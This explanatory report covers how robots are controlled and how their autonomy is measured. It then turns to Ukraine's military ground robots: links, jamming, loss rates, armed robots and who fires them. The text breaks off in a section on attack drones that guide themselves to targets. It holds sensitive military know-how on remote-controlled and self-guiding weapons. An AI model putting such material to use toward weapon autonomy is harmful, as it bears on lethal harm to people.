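# Robots in war, warehouses and homes, and the general control models being built for them

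## How a robot is controlled and how its autonomy can be measured

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, through cameras or other instruments, and moves itself or other things under the control of a computer. Factories have used robots since the early 1960s, mostly as fixed arms that repeat one movement on identical parts. Robots now also work in less orderly places. Ukrainian forces send them to the front with supplies and weapons, Amazon uses hundreds of thousands of them in its warehouses, and several companies use them to fold laundry, in trials and for paying customers. Some firms are also building general control models, often called robot "brains", intended to control many kinds of robot on many tasks.

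The word "autonomous" adds to disagreement about how far robots act on their own, because it covers both a vacuum cleaner that steers around a chair and an imagined machine with its own goals. Most robots in use fit neither description. Epoch AI, a research organisation that assessed robots on industrial, household and navigation tasks, notes that the large majority of industrial robots follow a script or a remote operator.

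### The control loop

A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and a camera has to grasp a crumpled towel by a corner. The camera takes a picture, and the software locates a corner, say 20 centimetres ahead of the gripper and 5 to the left. The software works out a small movement in that direction and sends it to the motors. After the arm moves, the camera takes another picture. The corner may now be 19 centimetres ahead, or somewhere else entirely if the arm has brushed the cloth, so the software works out a new movement from the new picture. The cycle repeats until the fingers are on either side of the corner, and then they close. The lecture notes *Intro to Robot Systems* call this cycle the sense, think, act loop, and a robotics course at the University of Washington calls it sense-plan-act.

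A textbook from Runestone Academy contrasts this closed-loop control with open-loop control, in which the machine carries out its commands without checking the result. A welding arm can follow the same path on every car frame without sensing it because the factory puts each frame in the same place, but this method fails immediately with a towel.

The loop runs at different speeds for different jobs: about 30 times a second for hand-eye coordination, according to *Intro to Robot Systems*, and around 1,000 times a second where the robot must control how hard it presses. Many robots therefore run one loop inside another. A slower program picks the next position for each joint, and a fast one drives the motor there. The usual fast one is a PID controller. If e is the gap between where the joint is and where it should be, the controller sends the motor the command

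u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The first term of a PID controller responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to where the error is heading. Engineers tune a constant for each term. Arguments about autonomy concern the middle step of the slower loop, where something has to choose the next movement, rather than the PID controller.

### Four ways to decide the next movement

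A person can control a robot by teleoperation, watching through its cameras and driving it or moving its arms over a communication link. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, compares this to puppeteering, with the operator painstakingly choosing every motion. The robot provides reach, strength and a body that its owner can accept losing. The work is slow because the link adds delay and the operator usually cannot feel what the gripper touches.

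Programmers can instead write the rules for a decision in advance. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for towel folding in 2010. *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010) describes how the robot lifted a towel from a heap, turned it in front of two cameras and searched for two adjacent corners, using only geometric cues that did not depend on colour or texture. It succeeded in all 50 trials on towels it had not handled before, but it was slow. According to the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011), matching every pixel across two images took two or three seconds, and the robot needed so many viewpoints that finding one corner could take five minutes. The team then wrote a faster method. The program started with every possible garment held at every possible point, measured only the hanging cloth's outline and lowest point,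 and ruled out each combination that did not fit a built-in model of how cloth hangs. All the program's knowledge of cloth came from the programmers, who would have had to do more work for it to handle a garment outside their list.

A third approach is to have the computer learn the decision from examples. The result is a policy, a program that turns what the robot senses at each moment into its next movements. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, reports that one popular method, ACT, can produce a good policy from as few as 50 recorded demonstrations. ACT outputs action chunks, short sequences of future movements, so the arm keeps moving between decisions. But the policy can perform only one task, and it needs retraining whenever the conditions of that task change.

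In the newest approach, developers train one large model on recordings of many tasks and then adapt it to a specific task. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Epoch AI finds that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts with this kind of broad pretraining. It cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison, across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, in which an adapted general model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. The robotics company Generalist reported in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model averaged 99% success on a set of simple tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for its previous model and 19% for models trained from scratch on each task.

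The label "general" needs qualifying, though. GEN-1 was given about an hour of robot data for each of those tasks, and Generalist says the model fell short of 99% on other tasks the company tried. A stricter test is zero-shot performance, which is how well a model does with a task, place or robot for which it has had no extra training. Epoch AI finds that developers rarely demonstrate this.

Working systems often mix these methods. Goldberg, who co-founded the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, says Ambi's machines combine learned models with conventional engineering and that, from what he has heard, Waymo's robot taxis do too. Both companies also keep people on call.

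### How a policy learns

In imitation learning, people perform a task or teleoperate a robot through it, and the recordings are turned into pairs of what the robot sensed and what it did next. Training adjusts the policy to predict the action from the sensor data. The policy learns p(a|s), the probability of each action a in each situation s. If half the demonstrators reach for the left corner of a towel and half for the right, a policy that learned the average would reach for the middle, where there is no corner. Recent methods therefore learn the whole distribution of actions and draw one coherent sequence from it. With imitation, engineers do not have to define success, and copying a careful person is fairly safe. Its weakness is drift, in which a small error takes the arm somewhere no demonstrator went and the next output is likely to be worse.

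Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own attempts. Each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The quantity it raises is

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ]

where π is the policy, rₜ the reward at step t, γ a number that is usually a little below one, so that later rewards count for less, and E the average over many attempts. On a real robot this is awkward. Early attempts are clumsy and can break things, and no sensor reports that a towel is neatly folded. Cadene and colleagues describe remedies: start from demonstrations, train a second program to recognise success in camera images, and let a person step in while the robot practises. With these, one method reached near-perfect success on difficult handling tasks within one to two hours of real-world training.

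Reinforcement learning can also help a robot outperform the demonstrations it learned from. Generalist credits learning from experience with part of the speed of its GEN-1 model, which can work faster than its demonstrations and folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. In both methods, people still set the aim by choosing which demonstrations to record or what earns the reward.

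### Why robot data is scarcer than text

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data for a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, which no one produces as a by-product of daily life. In August 2025, Goldberg estimated that the largest dataset collected by teleoperation, in which people control robots remotely, contained about one year of data.

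That figure was out of date three months later, when Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced 270,000 hours, about 31 years, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". By April 2026 the company had half a million hours. In November the chipmaker NVIDIA released 100,000 hours from an internal collection of a million, according to O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours within two years, with up to 600,000 people taking part. That would still be only about 1,140 years, roughly one per cent of Goldberg's figure for text and images.

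Most of these hours show people rather than robots. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a seamstress whose factory pays her an extra 10 yuan an hour to sew with a camera strapped to her head. Such video doesn't record how hard her hands press, and a human hand differs from any gripper. NVIDIA's recordings add hand and head tracking, which makes it easier to map the movement onto a robot, but O'Shei points out that video of human hands still lacks data on joint torques and touch. Simulation makes up for missing data for machines that fly or walk, but Goldberg argues that it works much less well for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a gripper holds a glass or drops it.

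Data still seems to limit robotics. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which describes a July 2026 model that used more than 100,000 hours of real-world data, calls good handling data "difficult and expensive to collect". NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model used over 400,000 hours of first-person human video, and 易 reports that its progress through a set of 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%, a real gain that leaves much of each task undone. Recordings of a robot's own motors and fingertips remain expensive, even as recordings of human hands get cheaper.

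### Operational autonomy and its scales

Operational autonomy is how much of an assigned task a machine does without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "autonomy" in much the same sense and treats it as a design decision separate from ability, since developers can have the same model with the same tools ask permission at every step or at none. A machine can have a great deal of operational autonomy without having goals of its own. Engineers on Earth planned the 72 flights that NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made on Mars, but the helicopter flew with no one at the controls because a radio signal takes minutes to get there.

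The best-known scale of automation comes from work on undersea robots that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank did in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, took it up to help designers settle which functions to automate, and how far. In paraphrase, it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
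| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

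Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level of autonomy, because a single number for the whole task was not enough. If an arm scans a heap of laundry and finds every towel corner by itself, shows them all to an operator who clicks on one, and then completes the grasp unaided, it is at level 10 for three functions and level 2 for choosing. The average, 8, doesn't show that a person makes the only important choice. If the arm had a weapon instead of a gripper, a court would ask about the level for choosing.

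Four numbers still leave out how a robot's autonomy can change from minute to minute and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A Waymo taxi drives itself until it meets something unfamiliar, and then a remote operator guides it. The Berkeley robot stood near the top of the scale, but only for towels. Researchers who study software agents have had the same difficulty. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) distinguish autonomy from goal-directed behaviour, learning, interaction with the environment and consistency over time. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades the complexity of an agent's goals separately from its generality.

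### Six questions to ask of a robot

For machines that carry, fold or shoot, six plain questions get further than a level.

1. Who sets the goal? It may be the engineer who wrote the program or chose the reward, or a user who types an instruction. It may also be a planner, a model that breaks a goal into steps and hands each step to a policy. A planner's steps are goals of a kind, but they serve one that somebody else gave.

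2. Who chooses the object acted on? This can come apart from the goal. NASA's scientists decide what the Perseverance rover is on Mars to study, yet the rover can select some of its scientific targets itself. The Berkeley team decided that there would be folding, and the robot took whichever towel it could get hold of.

3. How long does the robot run between interventions, the moments when a person takes over or corrects it? Ambi's sorting machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps out. Developers like to report unbroken runs, and these need careful reading. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without intervention, but a robot that fails once in every hundred shirts would manage such a run about two times in five. Nor does an unbroken run mean faultless work. Epoch AI describes a 24-hour run in which a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins with no intervention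 and a success rate of 99.4%, so that about five napkins went wrong and nobody stepped in.

4. What does the robot do when the link or the operator is gone? A purely teleoperated machine can only stop. Others hold their position, return to base or carry on with the task. Two robots that behave identically on a good connection may differ completely here, and the ten levels do not record it.

5. Does it learn from its own experience? Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a standard AI textbook that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes, say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. By that standard the Berkeley robot had little autonomy, for all its 50 successes. It also matters when the learning happens. Ambi's machines record their work, and the company uses the recordings to improve later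 versions of the software, which is different from a robot that changes its own behaviour on the job.

6. Does any goal outlast the task? A robot may keep a map of the building or a record of past errors from one day to the next, and memory of that sort is not yet a goal. The test is whether anything in the software still steers the machine towards some result once the assigned work is over. In the Berkeley robot nothing did: when the heap of towels ran out, so did its reasons to move.

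## Ground robots in Ukraine: carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded and fighting

A ground robot, which military sources call an unmanned ground vehicle or UGV, is an uncrewed vehicle on wheels or tracks. A common model is the TerMIT, a tracked platform from the Ukrainian company Tencore. It is 1.5 metres long, weighs 280 kg and carries up to 300 kg. The Ukrainian news site NV (2025) listed its top speed as 10 km/h, its range as 20 km and its price as about $13,000. Soldiers load these robots with ammunition, water or a wounded comrade, or bolt a machine gun on top.

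Ukraine uses ground robots because people can hardly move near the front and soldiers are scarce. Russian drones can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). In CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*, an officer of the 92nd Assault Brigade said that a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle on its way to a casualty, and that six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same man. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that front-line units often have 50% to 60% of the people they should have, and that in some sectors at most a dozen fighters hold five to ten kilometres.

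### Driving by video

Soldiers teleoperate these robots, steering by video on a screen, and the delay on the link makes this harder than driving a car. At 10 km/h a robot covers 2.8 metres a second, so if the video and the command together take half a second to arrive, it travels another 1.4 metres before a correction reaches the motors.

CEPA describes one night supply run near Kharkiv. A team took the robot towards the front on a trailer and unloaded it, then one soldier drove it while another navigated. Russian jamming often knocks out GPS, so crews in this company navigate by trees, towers and roads, with the help of video from a small drone nearby. The robot reached the front in under an hour, and soldiers came out of a dugout to collect the supplies. On the way back, the crew spotted another of their robots broken down on the road. They sent a third machine with a hook welded to it,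 which caught the broken robot after several attempts and towed it back.

A view from the air helps because a camera near the ground gives a poor sense of depth. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, describes driving a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. The robot had four cameras, but none clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit. He once spent nearly forty minutes taking it down a shallow ravine, stopping every few metres to switch cameras and piece the scene together. Ukrainian developers have tried to help with software. Militarnyi's *Combat Vision Integrates Situational Awareness System into Ratel and Tencore UGVs* describes one system that overlays information from the army's digital maps on the robot's video.

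Ground robots take a lot of people to run. In *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots*, Korshak describes a visit to a robot battalion in late 2025. Each operator had a team to help make sense of the screens and a coordinator who was also directing aerial drones, infantry and artillery. Others hauled the robots by trailer, guarded the trailers and did repairs. Korshak guessed that 200 to 250 people kept a few dozen robots running, and the commander had more robots than soldiers to run them. Korshak said the robots need a human operator, "full stop", when a reader asked whether they could be pre-programmed.

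So robots move people out of danger but free few of them for other work. Vladyslav Urubkov, of the military charity Come Back Alive, said in the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* (2026) that ground robots change which specialists a unit needs but do not reduce the number of people.

### What radio and Starlink each contribute

A direct radio link between operator and robot doesn't depend on an outside company, but its range at ground level is short because hills, buildings and trees block the signal. Pultarova, in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*, gives a ground-to-ground range of only a couple of kilometres. Developers there extend it to more than 40 kilometres by lifting a repeater to 150 metres on a tethered drone. Nearly all of the gain comes from the more distant horizon, which is about 3.57·√h kilometres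 away from a height of h metres, or 44 kilometres from 150 metres. The company that CEPA visited uses a mesh network, in which each radio relays the others' signals. The network reaches about 7 kilometres, or 30 with a small aircraft carrying a transmitter.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, avoids obstacles on the ground by sending the signal upwards. A robot with a Starlink terminal can in principle go as far from its operator as its battery allows, which is why the battalion that Korshak visited relied on it. But many terminals near the front share the satellites' capacity, so one may get as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes the video poor. Andriy Dovbenko, a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur, told Pultarova that this limits robots to about 10 km/h, so they need up to two hours to cross a belt 20 kilometres wide. Better video alone would not speed up a TerMIT,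 however, because its top speed is also 10 km/h. Rain, tree cover and vehicle vibration also weaken the signal.

Accounts differ on whether the Russians can jam a ground robot's Starlink link. Korshak heard that jamming it was impractical. The officer in CEPA's report said that the terminal needs GPS to locate itself and find the satellites, so heavy jamming can cut the link completely. Both may be right, since conditions vary from sector to sector. The officer had once helped to guide a robot that relied on Starlink alone and was carrying a wounded soldier across 1.7 kilometres of exposed ground. The connection dropped about every five metres, and the trip took two and a half hours. He thought that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

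A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but it limits how far the robot can go, and RAND notes that a blast or rough ground can cut it. Korshak's battalion rejected fibre because the cable catches on things, while the 92nd Brigade's company uses it in some terrain. Crews mostly combine links. One robot used by the 92nd Brigade's company has 16 connection points and switches to whichever works best.

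Relying on one supplier is risky, as Russian forces seem to have found. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*, Russian crews who lost access to Starlink had to steer their robots with handheld consoles, which brought the operators back into the open. The report came from ARMYinform, a Ukrainian military news agency, so the account is from Russia's opponent.

### When the link fails

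Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, considers the robots fairly simple and communication the hardest part. He says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that a robot without a communication link either stops or goes out of control.

If a robot breaks down or is hit while carrying water, the unit may lose the machine and its load. With a wounded soldier on board, the same failure can be fatal because it leaves the casualty stranded in view of Russian drones (Small Wars Journal, 2025). This has led to disagreement about whether to enclose casualties in armour. A metal box stops splinters, but Korshak heard that it becomes a coffin if a drone disables the robot. Rivero describes a successful evacuation in which a robot brought a soldier back from Russian-held territory in an armoured capsule, through repeated drone strikes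 and at least one mine blast.

A robot that could drive back to where it last had a signal would avoid many of these situations. In October 2026 the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision announced a navigation module that helped a human operator find the way without GPS. Sudolsky (2026) reports in *Farsight Vision unveils navigation module for UGVs* that the company planned to add automatic return over several kilometres by the end of the year.

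### More than 200,000 missions

Despite these difficulties, Ukrainian forces use ground robots every day and on a large scale. The figures come from the Ukrainian defence ministry, by way of UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*:

| Month, 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| May | 14,059 |
| August | 25,136 |
| November | 31,769 |
| January to November, in all | 203,019 |

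November's figure is 4.2 times January's and comes to about 1,060 missions a day. Units log each mission in DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence technology cluster, then verify the result. This is better than a commander's estimate, but Ukraine is still checking its own figures as one side in the war. The records also count towards ePoints, a scheme that gives units points towards new equipment for verified results. Crews therefore have a good reason to log every trip, and some of the growth may come from fuller logging.

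The totals cover completed supply and evacuation missions but not attacks. They do not show how many robots failed to arrive, or how many drove themselves for any part of the route.

Other figures make a rapid increase believable. Rivero writes that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, and that robots handled 80% of supply operations in the 3rd Assault Brigade and 90% in the embattled cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. In April 2026 the defence minister announced plans to contract 25,000 more in the first half of the year and eventually move all front-line supplies by robot, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. Rivero also repeats a Ukrainian General Staff figure that robots have cut casualties by up to 30%, which is much harder to test because it depends on guessing how many soldiers would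 have been hit if they had gone instead.

### The Lava regiment's mapped route

In October 2026 the Lava regiment of Ukraine's National Guard reported that a robot did most of its own driving on a supply mission near Kharkiv. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) is based on the unit's account.

The work began before the mission. Another robot went over the route with a lidar, an instrument that sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light travels to an object and back, so the distance is

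d = c·t/2

where c is the speed of light and t the time between pulse and echo. An echo after 67 billionths of a second means a surface 10 metres away. Many such measurements in all directions make a point cloud, and from the point clouds gathered along the way the software built a three-dimensional model of the terrain.

To use a stored map, a robot has to find its own position on it. Farsight Vision, which supplied technology for the test, has announced a separate navigation module that can do this without satellites, according to Sudolsky. As the vehicle moves, a laser sensor builds a new point cloud of its surroundings, and software finds the vehicle's position by matching banks, pits and slopes in the point cloud to those in the stored model. In this module, the match helps the operator locate a lost robot, whereas in the Lava test the robot itself navigated by the stored map, according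 to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026).

A map made earlier cannot show a new crater or a car that burned out overnight, so cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles during the mission. Software from the company Apex.AI chose how to steer around the obstacles. The operator could change the route and set the speed for each part of it.

The robot drove 93% of the 20-kilometre route this way, and the operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. InternetUA reports that the operator took over in front of dense vegetation. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* says the robot covered nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention", which is inconsistent with the regiment's figures.

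The handover was short, but it required a working link, and the regiment wants this software mainly for places where the link is weak or missing. Without a link, no one could have taken over when the software could not go on, and the robot would presumably have stood in front of the bushes. The method also needs someone to survey the route first. Korshak found that ground robots tend to drive the same routes repeatedly, which reduces the surveying work, but Russian drone pilots can learn those routes too.

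Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground robot battalion, says the operator is becoming a dispatcher rather than a driver. An operator who does not have to watch every metre of track can look out for mines and attack drones, and he hopes that one person will eventually supervise several vehicles. InternetUA reports his estimate that the software can now manage on average only 20% to 30% of typical routes, because of difficult ground and barriers. It is not clear whether he meant a share of the routes or of the distance. If he meant distance, an operator would still drive 14 to 16 kilometres of a typical 20. Either way, the 93% came from an unusually favourable route.

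### Tencore's AI KIT

Tencore's AI KIT is a module that fits on the company's own robots. In late August 2026, soldiers of the Achilles brigade used TerMITs equipped with it on a 17-hour combat mission. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) is based on details from Tencore, which sells the module.

Off the road, AI KIT looks for a way through or for tracks left by other vehicles. It uses the size and general nature of an obstacle, such as a fallen tree or a wrecked car, to judge whether the path is passable, without identifying exactly what the obstacle is. At night and in bad weather, it detects obstacles with a thermal camera. A fixed procedure, written beforehand, then determines whether the robot goes on and what it does if it can't. The towel-folding robot of 2010 also followed a fixed procedure.

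Militarnyi gives no distance for the 17-hour mission. A TerMIT moving at top speed for that long would cover 170 kilometres, more than eight times the range that NV listed. If the robots stayed within that 20-kilometre range, they averaged less than 1.2 km/h. They may have moved slowly or stood still for long periods, which the module's low-power standby mode allows. The mission's length therefore shows that the equipment kept working, but is little evidence of how well it drove.

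It is also unclear what AI KIT does without a link. In Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026), published on 11 November, Tencore's chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, said the main function users rely on is the robot's ability to detect that it has lost the signal and continue its mission by following pre-programmed actions. Three weeks later, in December, Tencore told the same outlet that it was still working on movement without an operator, communications or GPS, and that this was the missing piece for most of the missions customers had asked for. Perhaps the current version can complete a simple, prepared response and the company is working on something more flexible.

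Vasylichenko also said that, according to a commander's statistics, the module had helped save more than 30% of the robots. The manufacturer was repeating a customer's figure, and gave neither the number of missions nor a comparison with robots that lacked the module. Tencore had by then delivered just over 20 of the kits to combat units, with 210 more scheduled, so the result may be real but is based on few machines.

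Both tests have been called the first of their kind in the world. Tencore's test came about two months earlier, if its date is right. Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that Tencore was less sure in November, when it said its mission was "maybe" the first and named no unit.

### How many missions a robot survives

Kopach gave another estimate, that ground robots on active sectors usually last only three or four missions. A little arithmetic turns this into a loss rate. Suppose that the chance p of losing a robot is the same on every mission. The average number of missions it sets out on, counting the last one, is then

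N = 1/p

so N = 3 gives a loss rate of 33% per mission and N = 4 gives 25%. If Kopach was counting only the missions from which a robot came back, the average is (1 − p)/p, and the loss rate is 25% for three missions and 20% for four. Either way, a crew on an active sector should expect to lose a robot on something between one trip in five and one in three. At 25%, about one robot in eighteen would survive ten missions. With a $13,000 robot, each trip costs roughly $3,000 to $4,000 in lost machines, a price most commanders would gladly pay to keep a driver out of the area.

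Some other accounts are worse and some are better. A Ukrainian officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Not all of those robots are lost, since a crew can sometimes recover one that gets stuck. Korshak came away from his battalion confident that losing one robot was "a big deal" that did not happen every week. If the unit ran just three missions a day, it would be losing robots on fewer than 5% of them. But the unit was well supported and chose its routes carefully, and it kept its actual loss rate secret from him.

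Kopach's figure of three or four missions per robot can hardly hold for the whole front. At that rate, the year's 203,019 missions up to November would have used up between 51,000 and 68,000 robots, at least twice as many as the ministry planned to contract in the first half of 2026. Losses must be much lower in quieter sectors.

Better driving software can prevent only some of these losses. It helps when a robot stops because it has lost its link, and it may help when slow, hesitant driving leaves a robot exposed for longer. But Rivero writes that Russian drones destroy most of the robots Ukraine loses, and a drone pilot who has spotted a robot can hit it whether a person or software is driving. If Vasylichenko's 30% means that losses fall by 30%, a loss rate of 25% per mission would drop to 17.5%. The average robot would then last 5.7 missions instead of four, so units would still have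 to replace robots often.

Russia also loses ground robots, but counts of these losses can be imprecise. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 of them in eleven months of 2026, yet its General Staff's running total for the whole war since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Both figures come from the Ukrainian side, but they may follow different counting rules, and a robot that was hit may not have been destroyed.

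### Armed robots, and who fires

For 45 days in the summer of 2025, one Ukrainian robot, a tracked Droid TW 12.7 with a 12.7 mm machine gun, defended a contested road junction against repeated Russian attacks. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called this the country's first fully robotic defence of a position. "Fully robotic" means that no infantry were beside the gun. Drones watched the area continuously, detected movement and sent the target information to an operator elsewhere, who controlled the robot, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). People still made the decisions, but the robot, which cost between $10,000 and $30,000, replaced the soldiers who would otherwise have been at the junction.

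The corps' soldiers also attacked with robots that year. Mykola Zinkevych, an officer known as "Makar", said his men carried out a complete robotic assault, took Russian soldiers prisoner and recovered ground (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). Because of the two operations, the army expanded his platoon into NC13, a separate unit that uses ground robots only to attack and defend.

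NC13 reports more than 60 assault and special operations over nine months, 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines and more than 400 strikes. Many of its robots are one-way weapons that drive up to a dugout and explode. The unit also says it has saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych explained that destroying a dugout and the infantry in it would take up to eight soldiers, so when NC13 sends two explosive robots instead, it counts the soldiers who did not have to go. The figure would equal lives saved only if every one of those soldiers would otherwise have died. It may also overstate how many soldiers the robots replaced. At eight soldiers per mission, 6,000 would require 750 missions, but the reported operations, sabotage missions and strikes total roughly 560 even if none overlap. Larger assaults, in which robots replaced more than eight soldiers, may account for the difference.

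In the autumn of 2026 NC13 took part in Operation Vivaldi, a 3rd Army Corps offensive. According to Tucha, the corps had retaken 176 square kilometres and captured at least 250 Russian soldiers by early October. Part of NC13's contribution was a new tactic in which large bomber drones carried explosive ground robots and dropped them near their targets. This spares the robots most of the slow drive during which Russian drones could catch them. Tucha's figures cover the whole offensive and do not separate out what the robots achieved.

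The largest reported robot attack is also the least certain. On 6 November 2026 Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relayed posts from Russian Telegram channels about an assault by 28 ground robots of the 3rd Army Corps. Two supposedly had automatic grenade launchers, 18 had a pair of single-shot anti-tank weapons each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at Russian positions. The Russian channels say their side repelled the attack. They had reason to claim a victory, and perhaps also to exaggerate the size of the attacking force. Defense Express says only that the assault would be a considerable step up if the numbers were accurate. When Korshak asked Ukrainian operators in late 2025, the most advanced operations involved about a platoon, with robots carrying support weapons, and nobody had yet tried a company-sized one.

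A remote operator fired the weapon in the 45-day defence, and Korshak, RAND and Urubkov all describe remote control as the normal practice in 2025 and early 2026. Urubkov stressed that people stay involved, above all in lethal decisions. RAND adds that ground robots increasingly have some autonomous functions, such as highlighting enemy positions that the software has identified. On the four-part scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, this raises the level of automation for analysing information, while a person still chooses the target. The change matters because an operator who is tired or under pressure may come to shoot at whatever the software marks. Some aerial drones go further and already steer themselves to a target over the last stretch. The next section explains how they do it and what the law requires.

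Armed robots do not replace infantry. The Lowy Institute notes that Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches, hold ground and search buildings. After news in April 2026 that robots had captured a Russian position, RAND called the capture a milestone but expected robots to matter more in supporting roles for the foreseeable future, partly because wheeled and tracked robots cannot follow infantry over every obstacle.

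### The Phantom MK-1 humanoid

One proposed answer to that last problem is a robot with legs. The American company Foundation builds a humanoid robot, the Phantom MK-1, and markets it for military and industrial work. *Time* magazine reported in March 2026 that the company had sent two of them to Ukraine in February, initially to support reconnaissance. The trial showed that the manufacturer and Ukrainians were willing to try humanoids in a war. Two machines are too few to establish a loss rate or a success rate, and no measured results were publicly reported that could be compared with those of tracked robots.

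The argument for humanoid robots is that trenches, stairs, doorways and most weapons and tools suit human bodies. Current ground robots cannot do jobs such as searching a building. But RAND says wheels and tracks are popular because they are simple to build and repair, cheap, and easy to find spare parts for, and a humanoid does badly on all three. It also lacks the low profile that helps a small ground robot escape notice, and it has to keep its balance, so damage that would only stop a tracked vehicle can knock it over.

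Humanoids are also harder to control remotely. An operator can drive a tracked robot by setting its speed and direction, even over a bad link. A humanoid has many joints that must move together many times a second, and no one can coordinate them from several kilometres away over a connection that keeps dropping. Software on the robot would have to control the walking and much of the hand movement before a humanoid could do anything useful at the front.

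## Attack drones in Ukraine that guide themselves to a target

Armed ground robots in Ukraine normally fire only on a remote operator's command, but many Ukrainian attack drones can complete an attack after the operator has lost contact with them. Most of the country's attack drones are FPV ("first-person-view") models. A pilot flies these small aircraft using video from an onboard camera, usually straight into the target with an explosive attached. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, estimates that drones cause 70% to 80% of battlefield casualties, so even a small change in what their software does affects many people.

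### Why jamming led to onboard software

A jammer floods a drone's radio frequencies with noise, which blocks the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, complaining that standard FPV drones are "highly susceptible" to jamming. DroneXL (2026) cites a New York Times report that jamming makes roughly 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach their targets.

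Some drone crews use fibre-optic cable, as some ground robot crews do. The alternative is for the drone to do more of the flying itself, so that it needs its radio link for less of the journey. Ukrainian developers started working on this in mid-2023. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described a race between Russia and Ukraine to field such drones, but concluded that AI had not yet revolutionised the battlefield.

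Ukraine says that strikes using AI rose tenfold in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. These totals cover a wide range of functions. The government's online marketplace for soldiers lists image stabilisation among its AI products, along with target recognition and automatic guidance, so a person may have done nearly all the work in some of the strikes counted as using AI.

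### Who does what in a strike

A strike has five stages, some much more automated than others. The table shows the usual division of work between people and software in 2026.

| Stage | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
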